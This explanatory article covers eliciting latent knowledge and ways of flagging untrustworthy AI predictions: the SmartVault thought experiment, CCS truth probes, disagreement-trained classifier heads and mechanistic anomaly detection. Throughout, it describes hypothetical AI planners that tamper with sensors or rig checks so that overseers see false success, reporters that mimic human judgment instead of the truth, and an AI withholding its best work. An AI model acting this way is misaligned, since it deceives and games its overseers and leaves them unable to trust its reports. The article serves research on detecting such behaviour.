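# Disagreement Between Truth Probes and Mechanistic Anomaly Detection: Two Ways to Flag Untrustworthy AI Predictions

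## The problem of predictions that look good for the wrong reason

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of finding out what an AI model internally represents about the world when people cannot trust or check its outputs. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) posed the problem in a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment. A full solution would train models to answer questions truthfully even where no human could catch a false answer. Two more modest strategies would only flag reassuring predictions that deserve suspicion. One looks for disagreement among several probes for truth. The other, mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD), checks whether the model reached its prediction in the usual way. Both are easiest to understand through the thought experiment in the ARC report.

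### The diamond in the vault

Suppose an AI system guards a diamond in a building called the SmartVault, which has a camera pointed at the diamond and many actuators that no human knows how to operate well. The core of the system is a predictor, a neural network that takes the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted footage, and another model learns to imitate their ratings. A search procedure then goes through many action sequences and picks one whose predicted footage this model rates highly.

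The ratings depend only on the footage, so a plan that stops a thief gets the same score as one that lets the thief take the diamond and feeds the camera a false picture of it on its pedestal. Nothing in the search favors the plan that protects the diamond. More cameras help up to a point, but Christiano and colleagues are unwilling to rely on them because a capable enough planner might defeat all the cameras at once. They also dislike a setup in which people must keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

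The predictor got the footage right, which gives some reason for hope. To predict what a doctored camera will show, the network has to account for the doctoring somewhere in its computation, so the model contains information about the doctoring that never appears in its output.

It exists in the network's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer computes from an input and passes to the next. Researchers read activations with probes, which are small classifiers, usually linear, trained on the activations without changing the network. If h is the vector of activations for one input, a linear probe computes the weighted sum w·h + b and converts it into a probability between 0 and 1. Training means choosing w and b so that these probabilities match a set of labels, such as 1 for "diamond present" and 0 for "diamond gone". Geometrically, w defines a direction in the space of activations,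 and an input's position along that direction determines the probe's output. It is often easy to find a direction that fits the labels, but much harder to know what property of the world that direction tracks.

### Why easy labels cannot settle it

ARC started with a more ambitious device than a probe, called a reporter. This is an extra output stage on the predictor that takes a question ("Is the diamond still on the pedestal?") and answers it by reusing the computation the predictor has already done. People could train the reporter on simple cases in which a weak AI runs the vault, because they can follow everything that happens and label those cases with confidence. The hope is that a reporter that answers correctly in these cases will also do so when a stronger AI runs the vault.

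Christiano and colleagues describe two different reporters that this training could produce. Suppose the predictor tracks what sits at each point in space, while a human thinks in terms like "inside the vault", "in the robber's pack" or "out of the country". A direct translator finds the diamond's coordinates in the predictor's internal state and converts them into the human terms. A human simulator computes what a person would conclude from seeing the action sequence and the predicted footage, without using the coordinates. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, both reporters answer "Yes" if the diamond really is on the pedestal. If it only appears to be there, the direct translator answers "No" and the human simulator still answers "Yes".

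In the training cases, the footage never fools the people who label it. The two reporters therefore give identical answers on every example and incur the same loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce, so the labels cannot separate them. Mistakes in the labels favor the human simulator, because it reproduces them while training penalizes the direct translator for answering correctly.

Collecting harder labels would rule out some bad reporters but not all of them. ARC considered having a person run the vault and try to fool other people, then labeling each case by what that person knows. A reporter that imitates an ordinary observer would fail on this data. But the labels would still fit a reporter that imitates an ideally thorough observer, who checks the footage and actions for every software vulnerability a human could think of. That reporter would fail once an AI found an attack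 that depends on a fact about transistors that no human understands.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a formal version of this worry. In its model of training, an evaluator rewards the answers that match its own best guess. Suppose the evaluator never errs on the training cases but would err on some case outside them, and the training procedure has no preference among agents that perform optimally in training. Then the procedure may output an agent that predicts the evaluator's verdict instead of reporting its own beliefs. The paper calls such an agent an evaluation simulator, since the evaluator need not be human. In the paper's example, a model learns from an engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. Even if every label is right, "the code is correct" and "the engineer would call it correct" fit the data equally well,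 and they differ only on code whose bugs are too subtle for the engineer to notice. If the evaluator does make mistakes in training, and the mistakes follow a learnable pattern, then every agent that performs optimally in training is an evaluation simulator.

The theorem is weaker than its title suggests. It rules out a guarantee that training will produce the honest agent, but training may still do so. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a follow-up to the 2021 report, lists small gridworld puzzles in which plain training on labels should work, because there is little reason to expect the human simulator to be easier to learn. How often large models would learn the human simulator instead is an empirical question. The theorem also covers only procedures that judge an agent by its behavior, so it does not rule out methods that examine the agent's internals.

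Examining a network's activations does not remove the ambiguity by itself. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) trained networks to predict sensor readings. The activations of such a network will certainly contain a direction for "all sensors report success", because the network was trained to predict this, but they may or may not contain one for the truth. The two coincide on easy cases, so a probe that fits the labels perfectly could be reading either. Dropping the labels does not help much. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) proves that arbitrary features can pass the consistency test that one leading label-free method uses to identify knowledge. The most we can reasonably hope to find by searching the activations is a set of truth-like features, each of which behaves consistently like a true/false label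 but may track the truth, human opinion or something else.

### A flag instead of an answer

A narrow strategy is less demanding because it only has to flag the suspect instances of one behavior, such as predicting footage of a safe diamond. A flag can be enough for choosing plans, since the operators can discard every flagged plan and pick from the rest. But it does not tell them whether a thief swapped the diamond or hacked the camera, and it does not help with questions about anything other than the behavior they chose in advance.

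Christiano and colleagues use the word "narrow" in a different sense, which is easy to confuse with this one. Their narrow elicitation still means answering questions, but only questions that are already meaningful to the person asking and whose right answer would be unambiguous to anyone who understood what had happened. "Is the diamond in the room?" qualifies, but whether an object that an AI built from scratch really counts as a strawberry does not.

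In an appendix, however, they come close to the flag-only sense. There they mainly want to distinguish the ordinary causal explanation for reassuring footage from every other causal explanation for the same footage. They don't need the other explanation described, and would accept "it just happened by chance", as long as they learn that the ordinary one is false. A good flag would provide roughly that information.

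The disagreement strategy first searches the model's activations for several truth-like features that all match the labels on easy cases. It then flags a new input if those features, or the probes that read them, disagree.

MAD, as the Alignment Research Center proposed it, starts with an explanation of how, in cases without tampering, the model's weights and inputs lead it to predict that the diamond is safe. When the model makes the same prediction on a new input, MAD flags the prediction if that explanation does not account for it.

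### Trusted cases, fake positives and AUROC

Both strategies need cases that people are sure about. Roger and colleagues, most of them at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, provide useful terms for this. Each of their cases has an input, several yes/no measurements and a true outcome. The trusted set contains cases where overseers are confident that the measurements match reality. The untrusted set covers a wider range of cases, including harder ones, and an AI may have tampered with their measurements.

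This division could arise in ordinary AI development. A developer might first train an AI to imitate human demonstrations, which people understand well enough to rule out tampering. The developer would then reward the AI for good measurements, and its actions might become too hard to follow. These later cases are untrusted because people do not understand them, so nobody can label a sample of them by hand.

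The dangerous cases are among those in which every sensor reports success. Such a case is a real positive if success occurred, and a fake positive if it did not and tampering produced the readings. In one of the toy problems that Roger and colleagues built, the vault is a list in a Python program. A fake positive there is a program that removes the diamond and rigs every check, for instance by rewriting the function that turns the vault into text so that it always outputs "Diamond". "Real positive" and "fake positive" describe the case itself, while "true positive" and "false positive" describe a detector's verdict on it.

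The usual score for a detector is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that the detector rates a random fake positive as more suspect than a random real positive, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, a detector might give three fake positives suspicion scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four real positives scores of 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The fake at 0.9 outranks all four real positives, and the fakes at 0.7 and 0.4 each outrank all but the one at 0.8. Ten of the twelve possible pairs are therefore in the right order, which gives an AUROC of about 0.83.

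The AUROC doesn't require a threshold for raising a flag, which makes it useful for comparing methods, but it tends to make a detector look better than it would be in practice. With a threshold of 0.5, this detector catches two of the three fakes and wrongly flags one of the four real positives. If 100 of 10,000 reassuring predictions were fake, the same rates would produce about 67 correct flags and 2,475 false alarms.

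### Tampering detection as a special case of ELK

An AI that has tampered with the sensors has information that its overseers lack, namely that the readings are wrong. Detecting the tampering means extracting that information, which is why Redwood Research treats the task as a special case of ELK. Unlike the general problem, this case provides several measurements of the same outcome, and the outcomes are concrete and short-term, so people can collect many untrusted cases with readings attached.

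Roger and colleagues see two ways in which this structure could help. First, botched tampering tends to leave traces. If an AI hacks only one of two cameras, for example, their footage will blatantly conflict, whereas if an attempt to protect the diamond fails, all the sensors tend to report that it is gone. Second, a detector might check why the sensors agree. They ordinarily agree because they all respond to the same diamond, but in a fake positive, someone has made them agree. A network that predicts the readings accurately may compute that agreement differently in each case. Here Roger and colleagues draw directly on ARC's work on MAD.

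They think all this makes tampering notably easier to detect, but they call that view "quite speculative". *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization* makes a similar argument about another general problem, training strong models on labels from weaker ones. It argues that tampering detection is more likely to succeed than a fully general method, although the general method would be more valuable.

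How useful a reliable tampering detector would be depends on what people can measure. Roger and colleagues give the example of an AI that runs a power plant. People can check soon afterwards, and in several ways, whether the plant really generates electricity or the AI just buys power and resells it or hacks the meters. Roger and colleagues use alignment research as a contrasting example. If people can recognize good work only once they have a complete solution, no short-term measurement captures it, and an AI could withhold its best work without tampering with anything.

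## Flagging an input when truth probes disagree

The disagreement strategy developed from methods that search for truth in a model's activations without labels, because labels on easy cases cannot separate the truth from human opinion.

### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), the best-known search of this kind. CCS relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" cannot both be right if a yes/no question has a clear answer.

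CCS turns each question into a contrast pair, which consists of one text that answers "Yes" and one that answers "No". It runs the language model on both and records the activations. These differ partly because the texts end in different words and partly because one text is true and the other false. To suppress the effect of the wording, CCS takes all the "Yes" activations, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation, and then does the same separately for the "No" activations. A linear probe converts each result into a probability that the text is true. If p₊ is the probability for the "Yes" text and p₋ the probability for the "No" text, training looks for weights that minimize the average over all pairs of

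L = (p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term penalizes inconsistency, since the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1. A probe that outputs 0.5 for everything would minimize that term, so the second term rewards confidence by pushing the smaller probability toward 0. A probe that outputs 0.9 for the statement and 0.2 for its negation has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. A probe that gives the same output for every input has a loss of at least 0.2, which it reaches by outputting 0.4. To answer a new question, CCS averages p₊ and 1 − p₋, which in this example gives a probability of 0.85 that the answer is yes.

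Reversing all of a probe's answers doesn't change its loss, so a probe that gets every statement wrong has the same loss as one that gets every statement right. In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues scored each probe with its original answers and with its answers reversed, then kept the better score. This choice takes one bit of information from the labels.

On average, CCS was about 4 percentage points more accurate than simply asking the models the questions, which was surprising for a method that trains on no labels. But EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that built on CCS, found that the method's results varied widely between runs, datasets and models. Label-free methods have improved since then. *Unsupervised Elicitation* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) describes an algorithm that is competitive with training on human labels at answering questions about common misconceptions, checking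 math answers and judging helpfulness. However, that algorithm is designed to produce one good set of answers, and flagging disagreement requires competing sets.

### From choosing a feature to flagging a conflict

Collin Burns, the first author of the CCS paper, described a larger plan in a forum post eight days after the paper appeared. Burns guessed that models at the time might represent only something like "what a human would say is true". A much more capable model would probably represent both that and what the model itself takes to be true, and CCS could find either one.

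The plan depends on several hypotheses. Burns expected a model to represent only a few truth-like features consistently. Representing whether a statement is true, or whether people would believe it, often helps a model predict text, but representing whether Bill Gates in particular would believe it rarely does. Researchers could then list the features by running CCS repeatedly, each time looking for a feature that has a low loss but is decorrelated from those already found. Burns also expected one of these features to be the actual truth. The argument was that if a prompt contained many questions too hard for any human, each with its correct answer, a good enough text predictor would continue with correct answers. It would therefore have to represent whether the text so far was true.

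We would then still have to choose from the list. Burns imagined that this would take one to three more bits of information, enough to choose among two to eight candidates, and thought that even needing ten bits (1,024 candidates) would make little difference. One way to get a bit is to use questions that people have no idea how to answer. On these, a feature for human opinion should give probabilities near 50/50, while a feature for the model's own view should give probabilities near 0 or 1.

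One objection in the comments was that people can be confident and wrong, especially when someone is deceiving them. Burns replied that researchers can choose questions for this step on which people have no opinion. This partly answers the objection, but the method then needs a supply of such questions.

We can flag suspicious inputs without knowing which feature represents the truth. Suppose the list contains one feature for the truth and one for human opinion, and a thief has stolen the diamond from the SmartVault and replaced the camera's picture. The human-opinion feature indicates with high confidence that the diamond is safe, while the truth feature indicates that it is gone, so we flag the input. The human-opinion feature's misplaced confidence makes it hard to weed out, but it helps here by making the disagreement clearer.

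Flagging disagreements causes false alarms, which become more common as the list of candidate features grows. Suppose ten extra candidates each depart from the truth on 1% of good inputs. If their mistakes never overlap, the method flags 10% of good inputs. A short list is therefore better for flagging conflicts, since each bad candidate can cause its own false alarms. It is also better for choosing a single feature, since a long list takes more information to narrow down.

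### A suspicion score that needs no list

A commenter on Burns's post proposed a way to flag conflicts without writing out the list at all:

is_it_bad(x) = the highest consistency of any predictor that gives x a different label from the obviously good inputs

Here a predictor is a probe on the activations, and a lower CCS loss could indicate a more consistent probe. To score a plan for the vault, one would train a probe to be as consistent as possible while forcing it to put this plan on one side and a set of obviously good plans on the other. The score is high if a highly consistent probe exists, and low if every such probe is inconsistent, because then no coherent way of classifying the data separates the plan from the good ones. Training searches over the probes, so nobody has to enumerate them.

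The score also removes the mirror-image problem, because the constraint only requires x and the good inputs to get different labels. A probe meets this constraint exactly when its mirror image does.

The commenter argued that the score has no false negatives. If the diamond is gone in x, a probe that tracks the truth will label x differently from the good inputs, so it satisfies the constraint. The score is a maximum over all such probes, so it is at least as high as the truth probe's consistency. Adding other candidates to the search, such as human simulators, cannot lower the maximum. False positives remain possible, for instance when a human simulator labels a good plan as bad, but the commenter thought they would be acceptable in many applications.

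The argument is valid, but it rests on three assumptions. First, the model must represent the truth about x in a form that the probe can read. Burns seriously worried that this might fail, since a model might understand a situation without connecting that understanding to the sentence a person asks about. Second, the truth must score well on the measure of consistency, including on inputs the probe was not trained on. Third, the inputs that people consider obviously good must actually be good. If the diamond has been stolen in one of them, the truth does not give them all the same label and so fails the constraint.

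Gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the loss, may also stop short of the most consistent probe. The computed score is then lower than the true maximum, and a bad plan can go unflagged. This becomes more serious if a planner optimizes against the score. The commenter suggested that it might be fairly safe to search for plans with a high value of outcome(x) − c · is_it_bad(x), where c is a large constant, but such a search favors plans whose computed score is too low. Another commenter on Burns's post made a similar complaint about CCS in general, and Burns agreed that the proposal as it stood would not be robust to that kind of optimization.

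The most important assumption is about which set of probes the search may use. The commenter required this set to exclude coherent predictors that are "not interesting" while keeping the truth. The commenter's counterexample shows that the score is nearly useless without such a restriction.

### Three facts and eight truths

In the counterexample, a model stores every fact on its own axis. With three cases in the vault, the statement "the diamond is safe" produces the activation (1, 0, 0) in case 1, (0, 1, 0) in case 2 and (0, 0, 1) in case 3. Vectors with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere are called one-hot. Denying the statement gives the opposite vector, so "the diamond is not safe" produces (−1, 0, 0) in case 1.

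There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 directions w whose three entries are each 1 or −1. The product of w with the activation for case 1 is the first entry of w, and the product for the denial is that entry with the sign reversed. The other cases work the same way with the other entries. Each direction therefore yields opposite verdicts for a statement and its denial, and multiplying w by a large number makes the verdicts as confident as one likes, so all eight reach a CCS loss of practically zero. The table shows four of them, and the other four are the same directions with every sign reversed.

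| Direction w | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | safe | safe | safe |
| (1, 1, −1) | safe | safe | gone |
| (1, −1, 1) | safe | gone | safe |
| (1, −1, −1) | safe | gone | gone |

Suppose the diamond is safe in all three cases, people are sure about cases 1 and 2, and case 3 is new. The score measures how well a consistent direction can separate case 3 from the other two. The direction (1, 1, −1) separates them perfectly, so case 3 gets the highest possible score although nothing is wrong with it.

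More dimensions do not help. With d axes there are 2^d perfectly consistent directions. If g cases are known to be good, 2^(d−g) of those directions give all the good cases one label and a particular new case the other. With 100 axes and 60 good cases, that is about a trillion directions for every new case. One is enough to flag the case, so every case outside the trusted ones gets flagged.

The score would stay low for an activation that lies between those of the good cases, such as (½, ½, 0), because any direction that gives cases 1 and 2 the same sign also gives that sign to their average. In this unrestricted form, the score detects whether an input contains something that the good inputs lack, so a new camera angle could raise it as easily as a thief could.

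Salience can change this. Add a fourth axis on which every true statement has the value 3 and every false one −3, so that the good case 1 becomes (1, 0, 0, 3). Suppose also that the probe has no constant term b and a weight vector of length 1. A probe that reads only the fourth axis gives true statements a probability of about 0.95 and has a loss of about 0.002. A probe that classifies the diamond as safe in cases 1 and 2 but gone in case 3 has to outweigh the fourth axis, and with weights of the same length its loss cannot fall below about 0.12. If the loss threshold lies between these numbers, case 3 is not flagged. If the diamond had been stolen in case 3, its value on the fourth axis would be −3, the truth probe would separate it from the good cases, and it would correctly be flagged.

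Only the limit on the weights prevents the false alarm in this example. With weights ten times as large, both losses are practically zero and the false alarm returns. But the limit would also rule out a probe that tracks the truth if the model encoded the truth faintly, say with values of 0.3 and −0.3. So the flag depends on the truth being among the more prominent features, and no theorem guarantees that it is.

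### How many truth-like features a network can hold

One-hot facts are an extreme case, and the commenter did not think real networks store everything this way. The commenter worried that real networks might encode groups of facts, such as the claims that Democrats believe and Republicans do not. A network that learns to use the truth late in training could then combine the right groups instead of building a new circuit. A probe could also find other combinations. With 200 such groups, there would be 2^200 truth-like directions, far more than Burns's 1,024.

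A reply in the same discussion argued that this is impossible because a network cannot contain more features than its parameters can specify. The number of parameters in a transformer, the standard design for language models, grows in proportion to its depth times the square of its width d. If the best depth grows with the logarithm of the width, the number of features can grow no faster than d² log d, which is far slower than 2^d.

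The reply bounds the number of features the network computes, whereas the suspicion score searches over everything a probe can read. In the three-case example, the network stores three numbers, which a probe can combine in eight ways. The first commenter made much the same point, saying that a truth-like feature in the argument was just a direction with a low CCS loss. The reply would work as a defense of Burns's hypothesis only if someone could restrict the search to features that the network itself computes and uses. Even then, the bound is high. GPT-J, an open language model used in several CCS experiments, has activations with 4,096 dimensions, and the square of that is already about 17 million.

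Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), study a related limit, which is how many features a layer of neurons can store linearly while keeping them readable by a linear probe. That number can grow exponentially with the number of neurons if only a few features are active at once. So if a network has few truth-like features, it must be because training gives it little use for more, not because its activations lack room for them.

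Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, who tested CCS at Google DeepMind for *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, also doubt this. They expect advanced models to simulate many other agents and to represent what those agents know much as they represent their own knowledge. One of their examples is an agent almost identical to the model except that it is wrong about the point in question. A model might well represent such an agent, because imagining being wrong about something is a useful way to reason about it.

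They offer this as a reason why picking out the model's own knowledge will be hard. It is at least as serious a problem for flagging inputs. A feature that matches the truth on everything except the current input would raise a false alarm on that input, and if models routinely form such features for the inputs they process, false alarms would be routine too. Farquhar and colleagues concede that they have no solid evidence that many such features exist. They tried to get CCS to discover the mistaken beliefs that go with a political stance, and mostly found inaccurate and inconsistent probes.

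### Rival features in real models

There is better evidence that CCS can learn a feature other than truth. In one experiment from *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, the text mentions a character named Alice, an anti-capitalist who always gives wrong answers about companies and right answers about everything else. According to a talk on the paper, about half of the CCS-style probes learned the feature for Alice's view instead of the truth. This makes it risky to trust a single probe, but it could help a disagreement flag, since two probes that had learned different features would tend to conflict on questions about companies, where one of them is wrong.

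Other rival probes track useless features. Farquhar and colleagues added the word "banana" to half of the contrast pairs and "shed" to the other half, and CCS often learned to tell the two words apart. Both texts in a pair contain the same word, so a probe that detected only the word would give them the same probability and get a high loss. The probe gets a low loss by combining the word with the answer. It gives a high probability to the "Yes" text in banana pairs and to the "No" text in shed pairs, so the two probabilities in each pair add up to 1. Averaging p₊ with 1 − p₋ then gives a high score for banana pairs and a low score for shed pairs.

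The proof works for any division of questions into two classes, though it does not show that a linear probe can always represent the result. In the banana case, the networks evidently do store the needed combination in a form that a linear probe can find. If all the trusted, obviously good inputs happened to contain "banana", a detector based on these probes would flag every good input that contained "shed". Including trusted inputs with each word would rule this candidate out, because it would no longer give them all the same label. So the variety of the trusted inputs matters as well as their number.

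Fabien Roger's *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (2023) revealed a different problem with Burns's proposal to enumerate features by looking for decorrelated ones. Roger ran CCS 20 times on the same activations and forced each new probe to be orthogonal (at right angles) to all the earlier ones, so that none could reuse an earlier probe's direction. Accuracy fell only slightly over the 20 rounds. With UnifiedQA, a model trained to answer questions, it fell from 92% for the first probe to 91% for the second when Roger trained the probes on all the datasets together.

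Roger concluded that CCS does not single out one truth-like direction and that finding the right one would take at least 20 bits, because combinations of the 20 probes are often good candidates too. A CCS developer replied that the 20 probes might represent a single feature. If true and false statements form two well-separated clusters, many different planes can separate them and sort the statements the same way.

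Having many orthogonal truth probes doesn't guarantee a useful flag, because they may never disagree. Suppose every true statement has the activation (1, 1, …, 1) and every false one has (−1, −1, …, −1). Each coordinate is then a perfect truth probe, and the coordinates are all orthogonal, but they always agree, so even twenty of them would never flag an input. The experiment doesn't show whether Roger's probes were like this, because accuracy on ordinary test questions is little evidence of how the probes would differ on inputs where people are fooled.

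Rerunning CCS with new random starting weights doesn't produce much variety either. Roger found that the runs ended up with roughly the same direction, at least on datasets where the probes were accurate. The Alice experiment produced a mix of features because it had deliberately introduced a prominent competing feature. To find competing features that nobody introduced, a search needs to reward probes for giving different answers on actual inputs, since probes that point in different directions can still give the same answers.

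### Training classifiers to disagree

Research on image and text classifiers had already produced methods that do this. They address the familiar problem of networks learning shortcuts. If every training photograph of a husky has snow in it, "husky" and "snow" fit the labels equally well. The methods use these labeled photographs (the source data) and unlabeled ones in which some huskies stand on grass (the target data). They train two output heads, which are separate classifiers usually attached to one shared network. Both heads must fit the source labels, and an extra loss term rewards some form of disagreement on the target data. In the vault, the trusted set is the source data and the untrusted set is the target data.

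The methods differ in how much they push the two heads to disagree. DivDis, short for "diversify and disambiguate", pushes the heads toward statistical independence on the target data, so that knowing one head's prediction gives no information about the other's. D-BAT, short for "diversity-by-disagreement training", pushes them to disagree on as many target inputs as possible. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) argue in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* that both methods make a hidden assumption about the data.

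The assumption concerns the mix rate, the fraction of target inputs on which the underlying concepts differ. Suppose that, of 100 target photographs, 50 show snow, 50 show a husky, and 10 show one without the other. Two independent heads that each predict yes half the time will disagree on about 50 photographs, and at least 40 of these disagreements will be spurious because the photograph shows both concepts or neither. Heads that disagree as much as possible will differ on all 100, and 90 of those disagreements will be spurious. DivDis therefore works best when the mix rate is around 0.5, and D-BAT when it is 1. A flag for tampering would usually have to work at much lower mix rates, since one hopes that most reassuring predictions are correct.

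The alternative that Daniels and colleagues propose, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), asks for disagreement only where the heads already lean toward it. The user sets a lower bound on the mix rate. For every target input, ACE multiplies the probability that head 1 says 0 by the probability that head 2 says 1, and selects the k inputs with the highest products. It then does the same with the roles reversed. If ℓ(y | x, head) is the usual penalty for a classifier, minus the logarithm of the probability that the head gives to label y on input x, the loss on the target data is

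L_T = (1/k) Σ [ℓ(0 | x, head 1) + ℓ(1 | x, head 2)] + (1/k) Σ [ℓ(1 | x, head 1) + ℓ(0 | x, head 2)]

The first sum runs over the k inputs most likely to get a 0 from head 1 and a 1 from head 2, and the second runs over the k inputs most likely to get the opposite verdicts. The full loss adds the ordinary penalty for both heads on the labeled source data.

With 100 target inputs and a lower bound of 0.1, ACE normally splits the bound equally, so k is 5 for each sum. Suppose head 1 gives an input a 30% chance of being a husky and head 2 gives it 80%. The product for verdicts 0 (not a husky) from head 1 and 1 (husky) from head 2 is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. If that puts the input among the top five, its penalty is −ln 0.7 − ln 0.8, or about 0.58. Training reduces this penalty by lowering head 1's husky probability and raising head 2's. The 90 inputs outside both top-five groups add nothing to L_T, so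 training doesn't push the heads to disagree on them.

ACE repeats the selection for every batch and gradually raises the lower bound from zero, so that small initial differences between the heads can grow into distinct concepts. When one kind of conflict is much more common than the other, a variant fills a single quota with the most likely conflicts of either kind.

Daniels and colleagues compared the methods on versions of six datasets in which two concepts coincide perfectly in the labeled data. They varied the mix rate in the target data from 0.1 to 1. With its bound at 0.1, ACE beat the other methods when the actual rate was 0.1, but it got worse as the rate rose. With its bound at 0.5, it beat the other methods at rates of 0.5 and above but did poorly at lower rates, where the loss required more conflict than the data contained. DivDis did best at a rate of 0.5 and D-BAT at 1, as the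 argument about hidden assumptions predicts.

A further test used Waterbirds, a set of images of land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Most of the labeled images pair a bird with its matching background, but some don't, so the background is a strong but imperfect shortcut for predicting bird type. Both heads were trained on the bird labels alone. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the spread across runs. "Worst group" is the accuracy on bird type for the combination of bird and background where a method is least accurate.

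| Method | Bird type | Background | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7 ± 2.9 | 63.1 ± 2.9 | 51.1 ± 10.2 |
| D-BAT | 60.2 ± 19.4 | 68.7 ± 1.5 | 33.1 ± 23.4 |
| DivDis | 91.0 ± 3.2 | 72.9 ± 1.3 | 67.7 ± 8.1 |
| ACE, bound 0.1 | 88.9 ± 1.3 | 74.0 ± 3.6 | 53.9 ± 12.8 |
| ACE, bound 0.5 | 92.8 ± 0.4 | 90.7 ± 1.1 | 70.9 ± 2.3 |

DivDis and the better version of ACE recognize birds about equally well. For a flag, the background column is just as important, because disagreement between heads is informative only if both have learned something definite. The flag can be wrong about whether bird and background differ only when at least one head makes a mistake. This happens on at most 7.2% + 9.3% = 16.5% of images for ACE at 0.5, and at most 36.1% for DivDis. ACE reached this background accuracy without any background labels.

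When Daniels and colleagues supplied background labels for the second head, D-BAT recovered to 89.6% on birds and 91.8% on backgrounds, which suggests that its difficulty was finding the second concept. In the vault, nobody can supply labels for a rival concept they don't know about.

The difference between the two ACE rows shows that the choice of bound matters, and a user has to make it without knowing how often tampering occurs. Daniels and colleagues suggest training with a range of bounds and watching the loss on held-out data. The loss should stay roughly level until the bound exceeds the real mix rate, then rise because the heads have to disagree on inputs where there is no real conflict. This signal was very strong on artificial datasets and moderate on realistic ones. But they chose the rule for where to stop by looking at the true mix rates and test results, so it still needs to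 be tested on data where those are unknown.

ACE also shares a weakness with CCS. Two heads can satisfy the loss by disagreeing about something irrelevant, provided they still fit the labeled data. Daniels and colleagues list this as one of the method's fundamental limitations. A tampering detector can rule out one direction of conflict, because tampering in the benchmarks never makes the sensors report failure while the diamond is safe. When Daniels and colleagues applied ACE to sensor tampering, they therefore kept only the half of the loss that covers the opposite case, in which the sensors report success but the diamond is gone. This version performed well but did not beat the best existing detector.

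## Flagging an input when the usual explanation fails

Flagging inputs on which truth probes disagree only works if someone has found at least two features that behave like truth. Mechanistic anomaly detection works without such features, but it needs an explanation of the model's usual behavior.

### How the model handles an input

Paul Christiano set out this idea in his work for the Alignment Research Center. The behavior of interest is a function f that runs the model on an input and returns a number for some property of the output, such as the predictor's confidence that the diamond will stay on camera. An explanation π accounts for the values of f on the trusted set D in terms of the model's weights and the properties of the inputs. Given a new input x*, we want to know how much of the deviation f(x*) − E[f] comes from the reasons in π, where E[f] is the average of f over D. Suppose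 the confidence averages 0.7 on D and reaches 0.95 on x*. MAD has to determine how much of the extra 0.25 comes from things that normally raise the confidence, such as a locked door, and how much comes from something new.

The explanation has to be about the network itself. The model predicts stable diamonds because training rewarded accurate predictions and real diamonds stay put, but this explanation doesn't help with x*, since the same training also led to that prediction. After training, the weights alone determine what the model does with an input, so the explanation should need only the weights and the inputs. Two predictors can need different explanations even if they output identical footage. One might treat objects as basic things that persist over time, while another might simulate light bouncing off atoms, so that the diamond's persistence is a complicated consequence of the physics.

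Suppose the usual explanation for an unchanging picture is that the cameras pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the picture still doesn't change, but only because the robber built an object that reflects light in the same way. The explanation no longer fits, because the arrangement of atoms was not stable. It would not fit even if the fake matched the diamond atom for atom. A diamond normally keeps its structure because the forces between its atoms withstand small disturbances, but the swap was an enormous disturbance that the robber engineered to end in the same structure.

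Ordinary outlier detection would check whether x* itself is unlike the inputs in D, which can lead to both false alarms and misses. It might flag a vault full of party balloons because the input is strange, even though the model may predict the footage in its usual way. It might also miss a plan that looks routine but contains one actuator command that happens to freeze the camera's picture.

A detector can also look for outliers among the model's activations, which is closer to what MAD needs. Neyman (2023), in *Heuristic Arguments*, gives two reasons why this may not be enough. A simple detector treats all directions in activation space as equally important, although some affect the model's behavior much more than others. The difference between normal and anomalous cases also may not be a linear function of the activations.

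A small example shows the problem with linearity. Suppose three activations take the values (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1) equally often on D. Each activation averages zero, and no two are correlated. A new input gives (−1, −1, −1). A detector based on averages and correlations rates this input as no more unusual than the trusted ones, because it lies at the same distance from their mean. But the product of the three activations is 1 on every trusted input and −1 on the new one. If the model normally predicts a safe diamond because that product is 1, it must have made the new prediction some other way.

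Neyman, a researcher at ARC, proposes finding the features that explain why the model does well on D. One such feature could be a product of three activations. We then use only those features to predict the model's reward on x*. We already know the actual reward is high, so we flag the input if these features don't account for it.

### When a behavior has many reasons

A messy network probably has many reasons for predicting a safe diamond. ARC imagines there might be a thousand heuristics for why a picture doesn't change. Some may even be bad reasons, because the model may assign a small probability to tampering even in the trusted cases, where nobody tampered with anything.

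ARC's rule for this situation is easiest to state if the reasons never overlap. Let p_k be the share of the behavior on D that reason k explains, so that all the shares add up to 1. We don't know which reasons are bad, but if we prepared D carefully, we can be confident that the bad ones together explain at most a small share ε. A set S of reasons is plausibly good if

Σ p_k ≥ 1 − ε, summed over the reasons k in S

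For a new input, we calculate what share of the prediction each plausibly good set explains. The smallest share is the input's score, and we flag the input if its score is low.

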